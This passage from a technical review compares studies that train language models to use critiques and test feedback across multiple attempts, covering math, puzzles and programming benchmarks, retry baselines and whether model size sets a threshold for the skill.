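Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of harder math problems. With up to three attempts on HardMath2, the model nearly matched the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while single-attempt training improved it only slightly. They plot this result as curves but give exact scores for three tasks outside mathematics.

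| Task, with a teacher | Untrained Flash | Single-attempt training | Conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI grid puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain is 7 points, and two thirds of it comes from the language puzzles. Both figures are based on final scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement came after the first attempt.

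The trained Flash also did better on seven of ten tasks without a teacher. Its score rose from 75.0% to 87.5% on maze navigation, from 53.0% to 72.0% on a word-grouping puzzle, and by about 2 points each on poker and Wordle. On a code-editing task, it fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2024), produced something better than a tie on first attempts. It used writing tasks with strict requirements, such as finishing a sentence in exactly four words, the last of them "first". In the paper's method, CORGI, the model receives automatic critiques, for example that its output is too long. It gets up to four attempts, and its reward is the score of the best one. The control model was trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but with one attempt and no critiques. Both models received critiques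 in the test.

On the five kinds of task used in training, the Llama 2 control started ahead of the CORGI model, but after ten attempts the CORGI model led with 74.6% to the control's 70.7%. No change in the scoring scale can undo this reversal. On tasks that neither model had practiced, such as sorting students into groups that respect their preferences, the CORGI model reached 58.5% and the control 52.4%. But Llama 2 without this training reached 55.4%, so about half of the 6-point margin comes from the control getting worse. With Llama 3, the CORGI model beat the model without this training by only a point on the same unpracticed tasks, although it did clearly better on three harder ones, two of them in programming.

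### Moving the gain into the first attempt

For many purposes, nobody will be there to critique a model's answer, so its first attempt needs to be right. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B using critiques written by a much larger Qwen model, then measured its first attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on two-attempt conversations improved second attempts, but on most tasks it improved first attempts no more than single-attempt training did. On logic puzzles about who is lying, first-attempt scores were 35.2% with conversation training and 37.3% with single-attempt training. On shortest-path problems, they were 38.4% and 38.5%. The exception was a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, where they were 95.0% and 12.5%.

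They then changed the training objective. In one version, the model learned to produce its revised answer straight away, without seeing the critique, which was also the goal of Scheurer and colleagues in 2022. First-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzles rose to 80.2%. In the other version, the model learned to predict the critique, and first-attempt accuracy rose to 88.0%.

So the same kind of critique can improve revisions or first attempts, depending on what the trainers reward. That makes equal first-attempt scores in the other experiments less surprising and less informative. A model with more attempts left loses little reward by guessing at first and reasoning more later, particularly under CORGI's reward, which counts only the best attempt. Its first score could understate how good it has become at the task.

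### Other things the conversations could teach

The simplest rival explanation is that training in conversations teaches a model not to repeat itself. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time, two independent attempts will match at least 81% of the time, so a second attempt rarely helps. Liu and colleagues trained five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in conversations where the only feedback was a request to try again. Within five attempts, their success rate on math problems was 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher than that of models trained on single attempts.

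This improvement also spread to other subjects. After training on math, a 3B Qwen model scored 85.2% on MMLU within five attempts, compared with 66.8% for the version trained on single attempts. MMLU questions have four options, so simple elimination could explain this result. The Qwen model had received no critiques, so transfer between subjects does not show that a model has learned to use them.

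Single-attempt training makes repetition worse. In one 1.5B model that Liu and colleagues examined, it cut the share of answers that were new from 38.0% to 15.4%. A model trained this way is therefore a weak control, because a dialogue-trained model might beat it just by avoiding the added repetition. This matters less for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose single-attempt version did about as well as the untrained model on the three tasks with a teacher.

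Training could also improve how a model handles long conversations. When Gemma receives a problem in pieces, it has to wait for enough information before answering and then combine the pieces, but it receives no critiques. The maze and the word-sorting puzzle had no teacher either. These results make the training look more useful, but they make it harder to conclude that the model got better at using critiques.

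Another result from Klissarov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model both to respond to the teacher's hints and to predict them, then had it criticize its own answers without seeing the solution. It did better than a model with an informed teacher. Much of what it had learned must therefore have been how to find its own mistakes, which a defender of the base-capability view would count as task ability.

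The best evidence that training does improve feedback use comes from Cook and colleagues, who measured the model's loss on the correct answer after each hint. The loss is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. In a model trained on successful ten-turn conversations, the loss fell as the conversation went on, while in the untrained model it showed no clear trend. This result is hard to explain by random variation in answers or by all-or-nothing scoring. However, the conversation contains the model's own attempts as well as the hints, and better attempts alone would make the correct answer more probable.

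### Retry baselines after training

Feedback-specific gain, measured before and after training, would separate these explanations:

effect on feedback use = (feedback − retries, after training) − (feedback − retries, before training)

Neither Klissarov and colleagues nor Cook and colleagues report a retry baseline for their trained models. Cupiał and colleagues, who cite both papers, ran one, but only on models without this extra training.

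Two of the other studies made a partial version of this comparison. On one task, Bezalel and colleagues replaced the critiques, both in training and in the test, with a message saying the output was incorrect and asking for another try. This model did considerably worse than one with full critiques, but still considerably better than an untrained model that got the same message. So the model learns something about retrying from CORGI training, and the content of the critiques adds to the improvement. Song and colleagues found that second attempts were more accurate with full critiques than with a bare statement that the answer was right or wrong. But detailed critiques help untrained models too, so neither comparison shows that training made the models better at using the details.

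The fullest control is in *RLEF*, a programming study in which Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 to revise programs after seeing the results of a few public tests. A program counted as correct only if it also passed hidden tests. Before and after training, they compared up to three attempts in one conversation with three independent attempts. They used three benchmarks. The training problems came from one of these, a set of competition problems called CodeContests, and the other two were new to the models.

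| Test | Model | Independent attempts | With feedback | Feedback-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 8B | 11.8% → 9.7% | 10.5% → 16.0% | −1.3 → 6.3 points |
| CodeContests | 70B | 26.2% → 30.3% | 27.4% → 40.1% | 1.2 → 9.8 points |
| HumanEval+ | 8B | 65.3% → 67.5% | 63.9% → 69.5% | −1.4 → 2.0 points |
| HumanEval+ | 70B | 73.2% → 78.6% | 75.0% → 80.4% | 1.8 → 1.8 points |
| MBPP+ | 8B | 58.3% → 57.0% | 60.5% → 63.1% | 2.2 → 6.1 points |
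| MBPP+ | 70B | 66.9% → 67.6% | 70.2% → 72.2% | 3.3 → 4.6 points |

On CodeContests, training made the 8B model worse at independent attempts but better with feedback, which suggests that feedback use can improve separately from first attempts. That result is fragile, because on a second set of 117 CodeContests problems, the model's independent attempts improved from 9.4% to 16.2%, almost as much as its attempts with feedback. The 70B model's result is much more robust. On the same 117 problems, its independent attempts stayed at about 26% while its score with feedback rose from 25.9% to 37.5%.

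Independent attempts are an imperfect baseline because the model generates each one without access to its earlier ones. Gehring and colleagues also sampled the three attempts with little randomness, which makes them alike. When they allowed more randomness and many more attempts, the trained models still did better in conversation than with independent attempts.

They also tested the trained models with a placebo, test results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and a single conversation was less likely to end in a correct program, especially when it had more turns. However, the chance that at least one of ten conversations would succeed fell only slightly. Without useful feedback, the models seem to have made a series of varied guesses. Training had therefore taught them both to vary their attempts and to use the test results. The placebo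 may exaggerate the second effect, since false test results can mislead a model that has learned to rely on them.

One of their smaller experiments holds first attempts fixed by design. They used an 8B model trained on single attempts to write the programs, and trained a second model only to repair them. The pair solved 12.6% of the test problems, compared with 10.9% when the first model did its own repairs. On the other set, the figures were 14.8% and 10.2%. The differences are about three and five problems, respectively.

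### Training and the size threshold

If the ability to use feedback depended on size alone, extra training couldn't give it to a model that was too small. The Gemini result is evidence against such a size threshold. After training, and with no added parameters, Flash came close to Pro, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude larger. But Pro hadn't received the same training, which might have put it well ahead again. Flash was also already a strong model, and nobody had placed it below a threshold.

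Gehring and colleagues trained an 8B and a 70B model. With feedback, the 70B model led the 8B model on CodeContests by 17 points before training and 24 points afterwards, so larger models may keep an advantage when all models get the same training. But the trained 8B model had a larger feedback-specific gain on that test (6.3 points) than the untrained 70B model (1.2 points). Someone who tested only the untrained models might have put the threshold for using feedback at 70 billion parameters or more, while someone who tested only the trained ones would have put it at 8 billion or fewer. An apparent threshold therefore depends on both size and training, and a new training method can move it.

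These results do not prove that the skill was missing before training, because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model already shows some of the time. In the method that Cook and colleagues used, a problem contributes nothing to training if all eight conversations about it fail, because every reward then equals the average. The untrained student must therefore have reached some correct answers in conversation, by using hints or by luck. The training was also brief, a single pass through 2,000 problems. Klissarov and colleagues say they rely on and improve abilities that models already have, and Cook and colleagues suggest that the usual training after a model has learned to predict text may weaken such abilities.

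The 70B programming model gives some support to the idea of a hidden ability. When Gehring and colleagues trained it on single attempts only, its score with feedback rose by 5.4 points, but its score on independent attempts rose by only 1.4. They attribute this to a weak ability to revise that the model already had. The result also means that the separation isn't complete, since practice at first attempts can improve revisions. The 8B model showed almost no such effect, with a rise of 0.4 points.

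A failure to train feedback use would be just as hard to interpret. If conversation training didn't help a very small model, the model might be unable to use hints, or it might understand them but never finish a solution. In the second case, no conversation would earn a reward, so there would be nothing to reinforce.
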